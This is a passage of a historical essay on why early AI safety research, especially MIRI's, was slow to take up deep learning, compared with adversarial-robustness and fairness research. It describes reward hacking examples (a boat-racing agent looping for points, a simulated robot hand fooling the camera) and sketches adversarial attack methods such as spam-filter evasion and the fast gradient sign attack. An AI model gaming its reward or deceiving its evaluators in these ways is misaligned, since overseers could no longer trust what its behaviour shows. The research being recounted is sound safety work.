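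MIRI gave a similar but shorter explanation in its review of 2017, where it called the machine learning work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. Its progress scores are consistent with this. MIRI put most of the agenda under "error tolerance" and "value specification". On a scale of 1 to 5, it had predicted a 3 for each in 2016 but gave them 1 and 2, while its work on logical uncertainty and related questions got a 5. However, error tolerance had also scored 1 in 2015, before the new agenda existed. The problems were therefore hard for MIRI even without a focus on machine learning, and Taylor's wandering attention can't be the whole explanation.

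The researchers on the agenda later left MIRI on good terms for other projects, but they seem to have left after the work stalled. In spring 2017 MIRI reported that Taylor, who headed the agenda, was studying a theoretical problem about induction with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant. The departures help explain why nobody revived the agenda, since the team was so small that they could have ended a programme by themselves. They also caused the largest gap between MIRI's planned and actual spending in 2017. MIRI could have afforded replacements, because it had money left in that year's budget and was about to receive much more.

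### More money and more engineers

MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. About 42% of it came in cryptocurrency during a boom in prices. Even without the cryptocurrency, donations rose by about half.

MIRI's job adverts changed during 2017. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* offered internships, starting in May or June, in which programmers would replicate recent machine learning papers and learn to use deep learning tools. Machine learning experience was welcome but not necessary, and applicants had to accept pay below the market rate. By December, MIRI (2017) was generally willing to pay excellent candidates whatever they needed. It wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.

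In another advert, *ML Living Library Opening*, MIRI sought someone to read every interesting paper on machine learning and keep the rest of the team informed. MIRI evidently knew it was short of expertise and was willing to pay for it. If this shortage had been the main obstacle, the new recruits should have led to more work on neural networks.

Most of the new effort went elsewhere. In 2018 MIRI wrote that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up its research, whereas before it had known how to use only "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". This helps explain why earlier donations had changed its work so little. With more money in 2015, MIRI could have hired engineers but would not have known what to do with them. In 2018 it also relaxed its demand that recruits share its taste in research, though it still wanted them to come fairly close.

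The engineers' main task was to help find an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each of a network's internal numbers would affect its error on some examples. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. MIRI still thought that systems made this way would be too opaque to make safe.

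MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. Most deep learning researchers used Python, the language of TensorFlow and PyTorch, which suggests that MIRI's work was far from ordinary experiments on neural networks. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his technical work in 2019 as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs. He had earlier spent a month on trial with Christiano at OpenAI and found he did not much like experimenting with machine learning.

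MIRI's best-known new engineer, Edward Kmett, came from the Haskell community. He recalled having a lot of freedom and working mostly around the edges of MIRI's projects, offering software libraries, contacts and occasional help. MIRI did support some training in machine learning, making two grants in 2018 to people who wanted to retrain for safety work. One of them became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI.

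MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, having expected to spend about $2.8 million. Much of the extra money paid for recruitment workshops, nine interns and higher salaries. MIRI spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office, so the price of compute was clearly not what kept it from running small experiments. Hiring skilled people was harder, and only three new researchers and engineers joined that year. But MIRI did not require even these hires to know machine learning.

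### A programme that "largely failed"

Progress was slower than MIRI wanted, which it blamed partly on the usual difficulties of writing software. By the end of 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien described a research push as the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. Sabien dated it to 2020 and 2021 but probably meant the same project.

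MIRI's leaders did not turn to deep learning in response to this failure. In December 2020, several months after GPT-3 came out, they remained pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment and expected that whatever they tried next would probably not resemble the work popular elsewhere. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, over four times what it had spent in 2016. Money and engineers had let it do more of the research its leaders believed in, which did not include work on making neural networks safe.

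Not everyone at MIRI followed its leaders. Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI without replacing current machine learning. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a researcher says that they and MIRI agreed to treat the researcher's agenda as a reasonable exception to MIRI's secrecy policy. That policy makes it impossible to say exactly how much MIRI's engineers did with neural networks in private. But Soares described the secret work he found most exciting as an attempt to avoid relying on gradient descent, so MIRI was probably not hiding a large deep learning programme.

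### How far MIRI resembles the rest of the field

MIRI employed at least half of the technical safety researchers in late 2016, so its choices explain much of the early lag. They explain less about why other people stayed away from deep learning. In 2013, a safety researcher who wanted to train networks had almost nowhere to go besides MIRI. By 2017, that researcher could apply to OpenAI, DeepMind or Berkeley, and MIRI increasingly kept and attracted people who preferred its own approach.

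The timing also limits what can be learned about shortages. Extra money and engineers did not redirect MIRI, but they arrived after its tastes and beliefs had formed. If it had been able to afford two machine learning researchers in 2007, it might have developed different tastes. Its direction also depended heavily on Yudkowsky and Soares. Other leaders could have used the same donations to set up a deep learning team, much as Owain Evans had started experiments on neural networks at FHI.

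### From research to policy

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed direction in 2023 and explained its reasons in early 2024. It now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until researchers understood how to make it safe. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they had expected.

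Soares and Yudkowsky went further than MIRI's official position and thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found ways to enhance their own intelligence and used them. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the long run, and wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was looking for communications specialists and technical governance researchers.

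## Meetings and joint papers, 2015 to 2017

MIRI kept mainly to theory even after it had more money and staff, but elsewhere research combining AI safety and deep learning grew quickly. In 2014 hardly anyone worked on both. By the summer of 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind each had a safety team, and the two teams had published an experiment together. Between those dates, safety researchers met leading AI researchers at two conferences. If isolation or embarrassment had been holding the field back, these meetings might have changed that. But Bostrom's book, large donations and AlphaGo all came at about the same time and could also explain the change.

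### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held the first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organizing committee, including Stuart Russell, DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organizers kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission. One session was on how and when people might create human-level AI. Another was on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Other sessions covered jobs and the law.

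The caption of the group photograph names 79 people. Nearly all the technical safety researchers of the time seem to have come. MIRI's December 2014 research plan relied mainly on the work of six people, and all except Abram Demski appear in the caption or in the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015). Deep learning was less well represented. DeepMind's founders and Ilya Sutskever were there, but neither the caption nor the booklet includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio or Andrew Ng.

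The organizers circulated an open letter at the conference, and Galef (2015) announced it to the public on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They included Horvitz, DeepMind's founders, Yudkowsky and Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. About 8,600 people eventually signed.

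The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" but didn't direct anyone toward neural networks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the journal version of the letter, describes the previous 20 years of AI research as focused on intelligent agents, and relates intelligence to statistical and economic ideas of rationality. This view of intelligence is close to the safety groups' own picture of a utility maximizer.

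A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, divides the technical work into four parts:

- proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- making sure that those requirements lead to acceptable behaviour
- keeping out intruders
- keeping control of the system once it is running

The survey acknowledges MIRI's technical agenda and includes corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, among its long-term topics. It mentions some work on verifying neural networks but has no heading about neural networks. Well-known AI professors were endorsing a programme drawn partly from MIRI's, so a theorist could have left Puerto Rico encouraged to continue working on theory.

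### How "Concrete Problems" came about

Dario Amodei came to safety research by a different route. He had trained speech recognition systems at Baidu and then worked at Google. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could understand Americans perfectly and do terribly with British or Indian accents. While he was at Google, its photo software labelled a picture of a black person as a gorilla. The software had learned mostly from photographs of white people, and it did not flag the case as unfamiliar.

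Amodei looked for research on such failures. He told Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, that he found useful work on particular problems, but it was scattered across separate literatures and much of it was quite old. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But he told Wiblin he was unhappy that the safety community discussed general AI in abstract terms, such as having a utility function. This discussion seemed to rest on many unstated assumptions and gave researchers nothing to act on. Meanwhile, he thought machine learning researchers largely believed that AI safety was about machines maliciously rising up against their creators, or worried that talking about safety would encourage this fear.

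Amodei and five others who had been thinking about the subject decided to write down their ideas together. Chris Olah and Dan Mané also worked at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Their paper came out in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, explain five problems through the example of a robot that cleans an office:

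- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a few answers that people want to keep stray phones but not sweet wrappers.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
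- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Machine learning researchers had already published a lot on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, which were closer to the theorists' worries. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an extreme example of side effects, because it destroys everything its score leaves out.

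Amodei and colleagues addressed this worry with ideas a programmer could try. One could penalize the robot according to *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. But the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is also flawed, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A student could test each version in a simulated room by counting the broken vases.

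For distributional shift, they proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard set of recordings and testing it on noisy or accented speech. They wanted the recognizer's stated confidence to match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the words it marked as 80% certain would be right, even if it got many more words wrong than usual.

MIRI had announced its own machine learning agenda a month earlier, and the two lists overlap heavily, with both including side effects, human oversight of tasks that are hard to check, and unfamiliar cases. Amodei and colleagues thank Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's agenda, for helpful discussions. But MIRI's researchers wanted formal guarantees for very capable systems, while Amodei and colleagues chose problems people could experiment on straight away. MIRI's preference for theory therefore did not come simply from worrying about different things.

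In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues say that researchers had neglected side effects and reward hacking because only fairly complex agents in complex settings run into them in a serious way. This is partly convincing. A program that labels photographs has little opportunity to cause side effects such as breaking a vase. But a few months after the paper came out, Amodei saw reward hacking in a simple boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting targets indefinitely without finishing the race. Researchers could have looked for similar failures in Atari games well before 2016.

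### OpenAI and DeepMind work together

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in about July 2016. He told Wiblin that he went because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research. Christiano had already done some work there as a contractor. He joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its team for aligning language models (Filan 2021). According to Wiblin, Jan Leike came to DeepMind after a doctorate under the theorist Marcus Hutter and a brief post at FHI, a nonprofit-style research institute.

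It is clearer why the two groups wanted to work together than how they first agreed to do so. Amodei said part of his team's job was to get AI organizations to cooperate, and OpenAI and DeepMind hoped that sharing safety research would help prevent a race to release unsafe systems. The groups also had personal connections. Legg had given detailed comments on *Concrete Problems*, and he and Christiano had both been in Puerto Rico.

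DeepMind and OpenAI published their joint paper on learning from human preferences in June 2017, with three authors from each company. DeepMind (2017) called it part of an "ongoing collaboration", and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced plans for more joint work on long-term safety. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* on the concern that motivated the work, which is that a learning system's objective may not match what people value.

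To learn a reward from a person's choices between pairs of video clips, the researchers needed a formula linking the two. If the predicted rewards for each moment add up to *A* for the first clip and *B* for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

*e*<sup>A</sup> / (*e*<sup>A</sup> + *e*<sup>B</sup>).

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%, and with equal totals it is 50%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Even without access to the true score, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task.

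A program trained this way still maximizes a score, so Christiano and colleagues were still working within the older picture of AI. They had found a way to use the neural networks of the day to work on one of its central difficulties, choosing the score. OpenAI described one experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which fixed this case but not the general problem. Taylor and colleagues had worried about almost the same failure in their example of a machine that fools a camera instead of fetching a strawberry.

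The new teams were tiny. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team had two members, Amodei and Christiano, and a third was about to start. DeepMind's team had been only slightly larger at the end of 2016.

### Did the meetings cause the change?

Safety and machine learning researchers published at least four joint papers between early 2016 and June 2017, having published almost none before. The table shows which coauthors had attended the Puerto Rico meeting.

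| Joint paper | Number of authors | Authors at Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Orseau on interrupting learning programs (2016) | 2 | Both |
| Taylor, Fallenstein and Leike's theoretical paper (2016) | 3 | Fallenstein |
| *Concrete Problems* (June 2016) | 6 | Christiano, Steinhardt |
| Christiano and colleagues on human preferences (June 2017) | 6 | Christiano, Legg |

Every paper has at least one author who attended the conference, but so would almost any joint paper, because nearly everyone on the safety side was there. Attendance among the people who came to safety from deep learning is more informative, and most of them did not attend. Neither list of participants includes Amodei, Olah, Schulman or Mané, nor Tom Brown or Miljan Martic, both co-authors of the human-preferences paper. Of the 29 people Amodei and colleagues thank by name for feedback or discussion, only seven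 are in the Puerto Rico photograph.

Some attendees had been interested for years. Laurent Orseau had won prizes for theoretical work on general AI in 2011 and 2012 and joined DeepMind four months before the conference. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in October 2013.

Amodei's accounts of how the paper began don't mention Puerto Rico or the open letter. He gave one account to Conn, who interviewed him for the institute that had organized both, so he had good reason to bring them up if they had been important to him. He talked instead about the failures of speech and image systems, and said he had become especially interested in reinforcement learning during the previous year because it lets machines act directly on the world. This is better evidence for progress in AI as a cause than for the meetings. AlphaGo, the best-known success of reinforcement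 learning, was announced in January 2016, and Amodei and colleagues list Go among the recent advances in their introduction.

The strongest link to the conference is financial. After Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute used Musk's donation to make grants, one of which partly paid for Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. He might have found the time anyway, since he was a doctoral student with some paid work at OpenAI. But the grant shows that the conference could affect research without changing anyone's mind about what to study.

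The conference may have had a larger effect through OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015. Two of its founders, Musk and Sutskever, were in Puerto Rico. If the conference contributed to OpenAI's founding, it indirectly created one of the first company safety teams. But Musk had been speaking publicly about the dangers of AI since 2014, and he and Sutskever could easily have met without the conference.

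Burden says that attention from Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning brought people and money to the field. He thinks deep learning also encouraged experiments by giving researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. The book also influenced the conference, since the survey of research questions thanks Bostrom for it. Without the conference, most of the other causes would therefore still have been present, though the grants might have come later or gone to different people.

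### Isolation and stigma after the meetings

Christiano moved toward deep learning, but most of MIRI did not, even though Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein had all been invited to the Puerto Rico conference, where they could meet machine learning researchers. This counts against isolation as the reason safety researchers had stayed away from deep learning. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to the first. MIRI reported that Soares sat on a panel there about technical safety with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and debated with LeCun. Within about a year, MIRI was hiring engineers to look for an alternative to the methods behind deep learning.

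However, a weekend of talks does much less to reduce isolation than the daily help Christiano and Leike had from their colleagues. The comparison counts against the idea that safety researchers hadn't heard about deep learning or met the people working on it. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if MIRI had shared a building with a deep learning group.

Stigma also persisted after the first conference. In December 2015 machine learning researchers held a symposium at the NIPS conference on the effects of their work. The announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), concentrates on privacy, military robots, employment and legal liability. It urges the field to join the public debate to avoid becoming its victim, and gives genetic engineering as an example of a field that did. In the summer of 2016 Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers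 insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The same researchers then described work on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would also matter for advanced AI.

By the time of Asilomar, opinion was divided. MIRI reported that a number of top AI researchers had signed principles that included cautions about superintelligent AI. It also quoted a report to the US Department of Defense from JASON, a group of scientific advisers, which called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

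*Concrete Problems* offered researchers a way around this argument. Amodei and colleagues wrote that nobody had to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively, so a researcher could study reward hacking without telling colleagues that it might cause a global catastrophe. Google was willing to publicly support work presented this way. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on the company's research blog and described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". If stigma had been a serious obstacle, a paper like this should have helped more than an open letter, because it changed what researchers had to say publicly to take part.

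Amodei's description of his colleagues in July 2017 suggests that the main obstacles at OpenAI were different by then. He told Wiblin that most of them thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. The human-preferences paper persuaded some of them, while others considered it ordinary machine learning and could not see how it related to general AI. When hiring, he found plenty of people who cared about safety but too few with very strong machine learning skills. But OpenAI's staff had chosen to work for a laboratory that talked openly about general AI and its dangers, so their attitudes are a poor guide to those a student would have met in an ordinary university department.

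## Two communities that engaged earlier: adversarial robustness and fairness

By the time OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint experiment, two other groups had spent years studying how machine learning goes wrong. Researchers in adversarial robustness study inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions treat some people worse than others because of traits such as race or sex. Both worked in the same years as MIRI and FHI and with the same technology, but neither was thinking about a future machine that maximizes a score. What they achieved gives a rough idea of how much a lack of compute, money or respectability could have held back AI safety researchers.

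### Spammers as the first adversaries

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field of adversarial machine learning to 2004, a decade before attacks on image networks became well known. That year, researchers showed that a few changes to an email could easily get it past a spam filter. The filters were linear classifiers, which score each word and block a message if the total is too high. Suppose "lottery" scores 3 and the filter blocks anything above 2. A spammer can misspell "lottery", or add "meeting" and "regards", which score −1 each and bring the total down to 1.

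Spam filters faced real attackers who adapted to them. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, and when filters began extracting that text, spammers added random noise to the images. NIPS held a workshop on such problems in 2007, five years before AlexNet.

Security researchers then attacked other kinds of classifier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013) altered malicious PDF files so that detection programs would miss them. They calculated which small changes to a file would most reduce its chance of being flagged. The method worked on several common classifiers, including neural networks, though the networks were small, unlike the deep ones that had won the ImageNet contest.

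These security researchers most closely resemble the safety researchers, because they too started out worried about harm rather than interested in neural networks. They were experimenting on neural networks within about a year of AlexNet.

### Fooling image networks

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the same weakness in image networks. In a Scale AI interview, he says he discovered it in 2011 and left it "in my drawer" for almost two years because he was too lazy to publish. His colleague Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on several odd properties of neural networks, but most of the material on the other properties was dropped.

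*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* came out in December 2013. Seven machine learning researchers wrote it, several of them at Google, including Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, and Ian Goodfellow, then a doctoral student in Montreal. For each picture, they searched for a tiny change that would make a network give the wrong answer. They fooled AlexNet, among other networks, by changing photographs in ways people could not see. The same altered picture often fooled other networks, even ones with a different design or different training pictures, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained network.

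A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all by then at Google, published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a much faster attack. They argued that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear, whereas many people had blamed their complicated, non-linear behaviour. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by a small amount *ε* in the most damaging direction, and the average size of the weights is *m*, the sum changes by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With a shift of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.1, the sum changes by only 0.1 for 100 inputs, but by 150 for 150,000 inputs, about as many as in a small colour photograph. Many invisible changes thus add up to a large one. The spam filters, which were linear by design, had failed in much the same way.

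The attack changes a picture *x* by

*ε* × sign(∇<sub>x</sub> *J*),

where *J* is the network's error on the picture. The expression ∇<sub>x</sub> *J* measures how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker brightens every pixel for which that raises the error and darkens the others, all by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object, such as frogs and aeroplanes).

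| Model | Pictures | Wrong answers after the attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep "maxout" network | MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep convolutional "maxout" network | CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network misclassified under 1% of unaltered digits. The changes to the digits were visible, since each pixel's brightness shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read them easily. On a larger photograph, a change too small to see fooled GoogLeNet, one of the best image networks of the time.

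They also trained a network on both ordinary and altered digits. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Combining twelve networks hardly helped, as the error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them together.

Goodfellow and colleagues do not report their hardware or running times. They used Theano and Pylearn2, which were free, and DistBelief, Google's system for spreading training over many machines. But the training set has only 60,000 digit pictures of 784 pixels each. Two gaming cards had been enough for AlexNet's far larger collection, so one would have been ample for the digits. Attacking a trained network takes a single calculation of the kind that training repeats constantly. Szegedy's original search had been too slow to use during training, and a better formula solved that problem without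 a bigger budget.

A third paper illustrates the point about cost more clearly, because its best-known results didn't require training a network. For *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, at the University of Wyoming and Cornell, used a pre-trained copy of AlexNet that came with the free software Caffe. They evolved patterns that mean nothing to a person but that the network placed in familiar categories with near-certainty. Their paper and Goodfellow's both appeared in December 2014, the same month as MIRI's technical agenda.

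It is less clear that these image researchers were worried about harm. Szegedy's interviewer remarks that the first paper presented its finding as a curiosity, and that people started discussing such examples mainly as a safety problem only later. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow accepts that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. He thought they mattered because training on them could improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and because some systems, such as spam filters, have adversaries. By 2018 research had become so detached from actual attacks that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* urged anyone who studied an attack as a security problem to give at least one convincing example of where it might happen.

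### Fairness before deep learning

Fairness research began with theory. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the credit card company Capital One was using an advertising network to help choose which cards to show visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups by income, shopping habits and other details. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) asked what it would mean for such a system to be fair.

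Their answer was that it should treat similar people similarly. A classifier *M* gives each person a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of seeing the better card. For any two people *x* and *y*, fairness requires

*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and *D* measures how differently the system treats them. If two applicants differ by only 0.05 and one has a 70% chance of seeing the better card, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%. A standard method called linear programming then finds the rule that costs the company least while keeping to this limit. Dwork and colleagues also showed that equal rates for different groups are not enough. A company could meet a quota by deliberately choosing the wrong people from a minority, and then point to the bad results. The hard part is agreeing on *d*, which they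 hoped a regulator or civil rights organization might supply.

None of this involves neural networks, although one of the five authors, Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto, had been a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton. A lack of skill therefore can't explain why they left neural networks out. Their definition applies to any classifier, so they didn't need to study a particular one. MIRI defended its own theory in a similar way.

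On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at the NIPS conference in Montreal. The workshop's abstract, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents it as a response to a White House report on big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it.

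The mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. Michael Tschantz presented an experiment with fake web users who differed only in sex. Google showed the "men" far more ads for help getting jobs that paid over $200,000, though the advertisers, rather than Google, might have been responsible for the difference. Other speakers discussed how to correct for past racism when sorting job applications, and how to prove that an organization had applied the same rule to everyone. None of the talks O'Neil describes was about deep learning, though she missed the first two.

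### From word lists to face analysis

Fairness researchers began studying neural networks through work on language. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and simple arithmetic on the vectors can solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen".

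In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic completes the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They downloaded an embedding that Google had already trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each word, and automatically generated 150 analogies between "she" and "he". Ten online workers judged each analogy. Of the 150 analogies, 72 seemed appropriate to at least half of the workers who judged them, and 29 seemed stereotypical to at least half, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon".

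They also found a way to reduce the bias. They compared pairs such as "she" and "he" to identify a direction *g* that captures most of the difference between male and female words. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part of its vector *w* that lies along *g*, leaving *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, and then rescaled the result to the original length of *w*.

This work involved a neural network only in a narrow sense. The embedding was made with word2vec, which uses a very shallow network, and the bias was much the same in GloVe, an embedding made without a neural network.

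Clearer evidence about deep learning came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM and the Chinese company Face++ said their services used deep learning, while Microsoft mentioned only "advanced statistical algorithms". The common test collections were unsuitable for checking performance on darker skin, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

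| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The figures are error rates from April and May 2017. A customer who saw only the last column would not know that Microsoft's service failed for one in five darker-skinned women and for no lighter-skinned men. The pattern was the same among South African members alone, whose photographs were good and whose skin tones varied widely, so the lower quality of photographs from some other African parliaments seems unlikely to explain the gap.

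Most of the work behind these results was choosing and labelling photographs. Three people labelled each face, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Running all the faces through three services takes 3,810 queries. Buolamwini and Gebru trained no network and did not need to know how the services worked. The project began as Buolamwini's master's thesis at the MIT Media Lab, so a student with access to a product could do research on deployed deep learning that large companies had not published.

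### Was fairness research early?

Fairness researchers were hardly faster than safety researchers to take up deep learning after AlexNet. Bolukbasi and colleagues published in July 2016, a month after *Concrete Problems*, using a kind of embedding that had been freely available since 2013. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in spring 2017, while Christiano and Leike were finishing the experiments on human feedback. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe earlier work on fair algorithms as mostly about classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and in 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru still found only a handful of studies of fairness in computer vision.

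Fairness researchers had a better reason than safety researchers for turning to deep learning late. They studied how automated decisions were affecting people, and in 2014 the systems that chose credit offers or ranked job applicants mostly used simpler methods. Deep learning became relevant to their work as companies put it into products. Safety researchers thinking about the AI of 2040 had no such reason to follow the products then in use, and arguably had more reason to look at the newest methods.

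The similar timing counts somewhat against the framing explanation. Fairness researchers never thought of AI as a superintelligent maximizer, yet they took about as long as safety researchers to start studying neural networks. But the two groups could have been late for different reasons, and both started from theories so general that the kind of system seemed unimportant.

### The three communities compared

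| | AI safety, to 2016 | Adversarial robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a typical early study | None, as most was theory | A graphics card, or a downloaded network | Almost none |
| Who paid | Donors, and later companies | Google and universities | Microsoft, IBM and universities |
| Main disciplines | Mathematics and philosophy | Machine learning and computer security | Computer science, law and social science |
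| University posts | Few, and mostly outside computer science | Many | Many |
| Reputation in machine learning | Often an object of ridicule | Good | Little known in 2011, established by 2018 |
| Harm already occurring | Not the kind it feared | Yes for spam and malware, hardly for image networks | Yes |

Compute explains very little of the difference between these groups. Some of the most influential early papers needed a graphics card, a downloaded network or an account with a commercial service, all of which MIRI could have afforded. The work researchers were paid to do mattered more. Publishing machine learning papers was part of the job for Goodfellow at Google and Biggio at an Italian university, but a logician at MIRI would have had to put aside the work they were hired for.

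Academic posts also helped fairness research spread quickly. O'Neil recalls that in 2011, as far as she knew, nobody else was working on the questions discussed at the workshop. By autumn 2017 students could take a university course on them, for which Narayanan (2017) wrote an *Annotated reading list for COS 597E*. The subject got its own conference in early 2018, and FAccT lists organizers from Cornell, Haverford, Northeastern and New York University, among others. Unlike MIRI, these organizers could supervise students and give them a recognized place to publish.

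Both groups also risked less to their reputations, because people could see that a network had mistaken a picture or that a face service failed for darker-skinned women without accepting a forecast about superintelligence. Machine learning researchers were evidently willing to reward work on the faults of their own systems. ICLR, which published Szegedy's paper, made it the runner-up for its test-of-time award in 2024, and researchers are still trying to explain the effect it described, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

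Real victims made fairness research easier to justify, as real spammers did for early security work. But according to Biggio and Roli, more than 150 papers on attacks against image networks appeared in about two years, although hardly anyone was attacking these networks outside the laboratory. A surprising failure that a student could reproduce in an afternoon was therefore enough for a field to grow, even without existing harm.

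### What the comparison rules out

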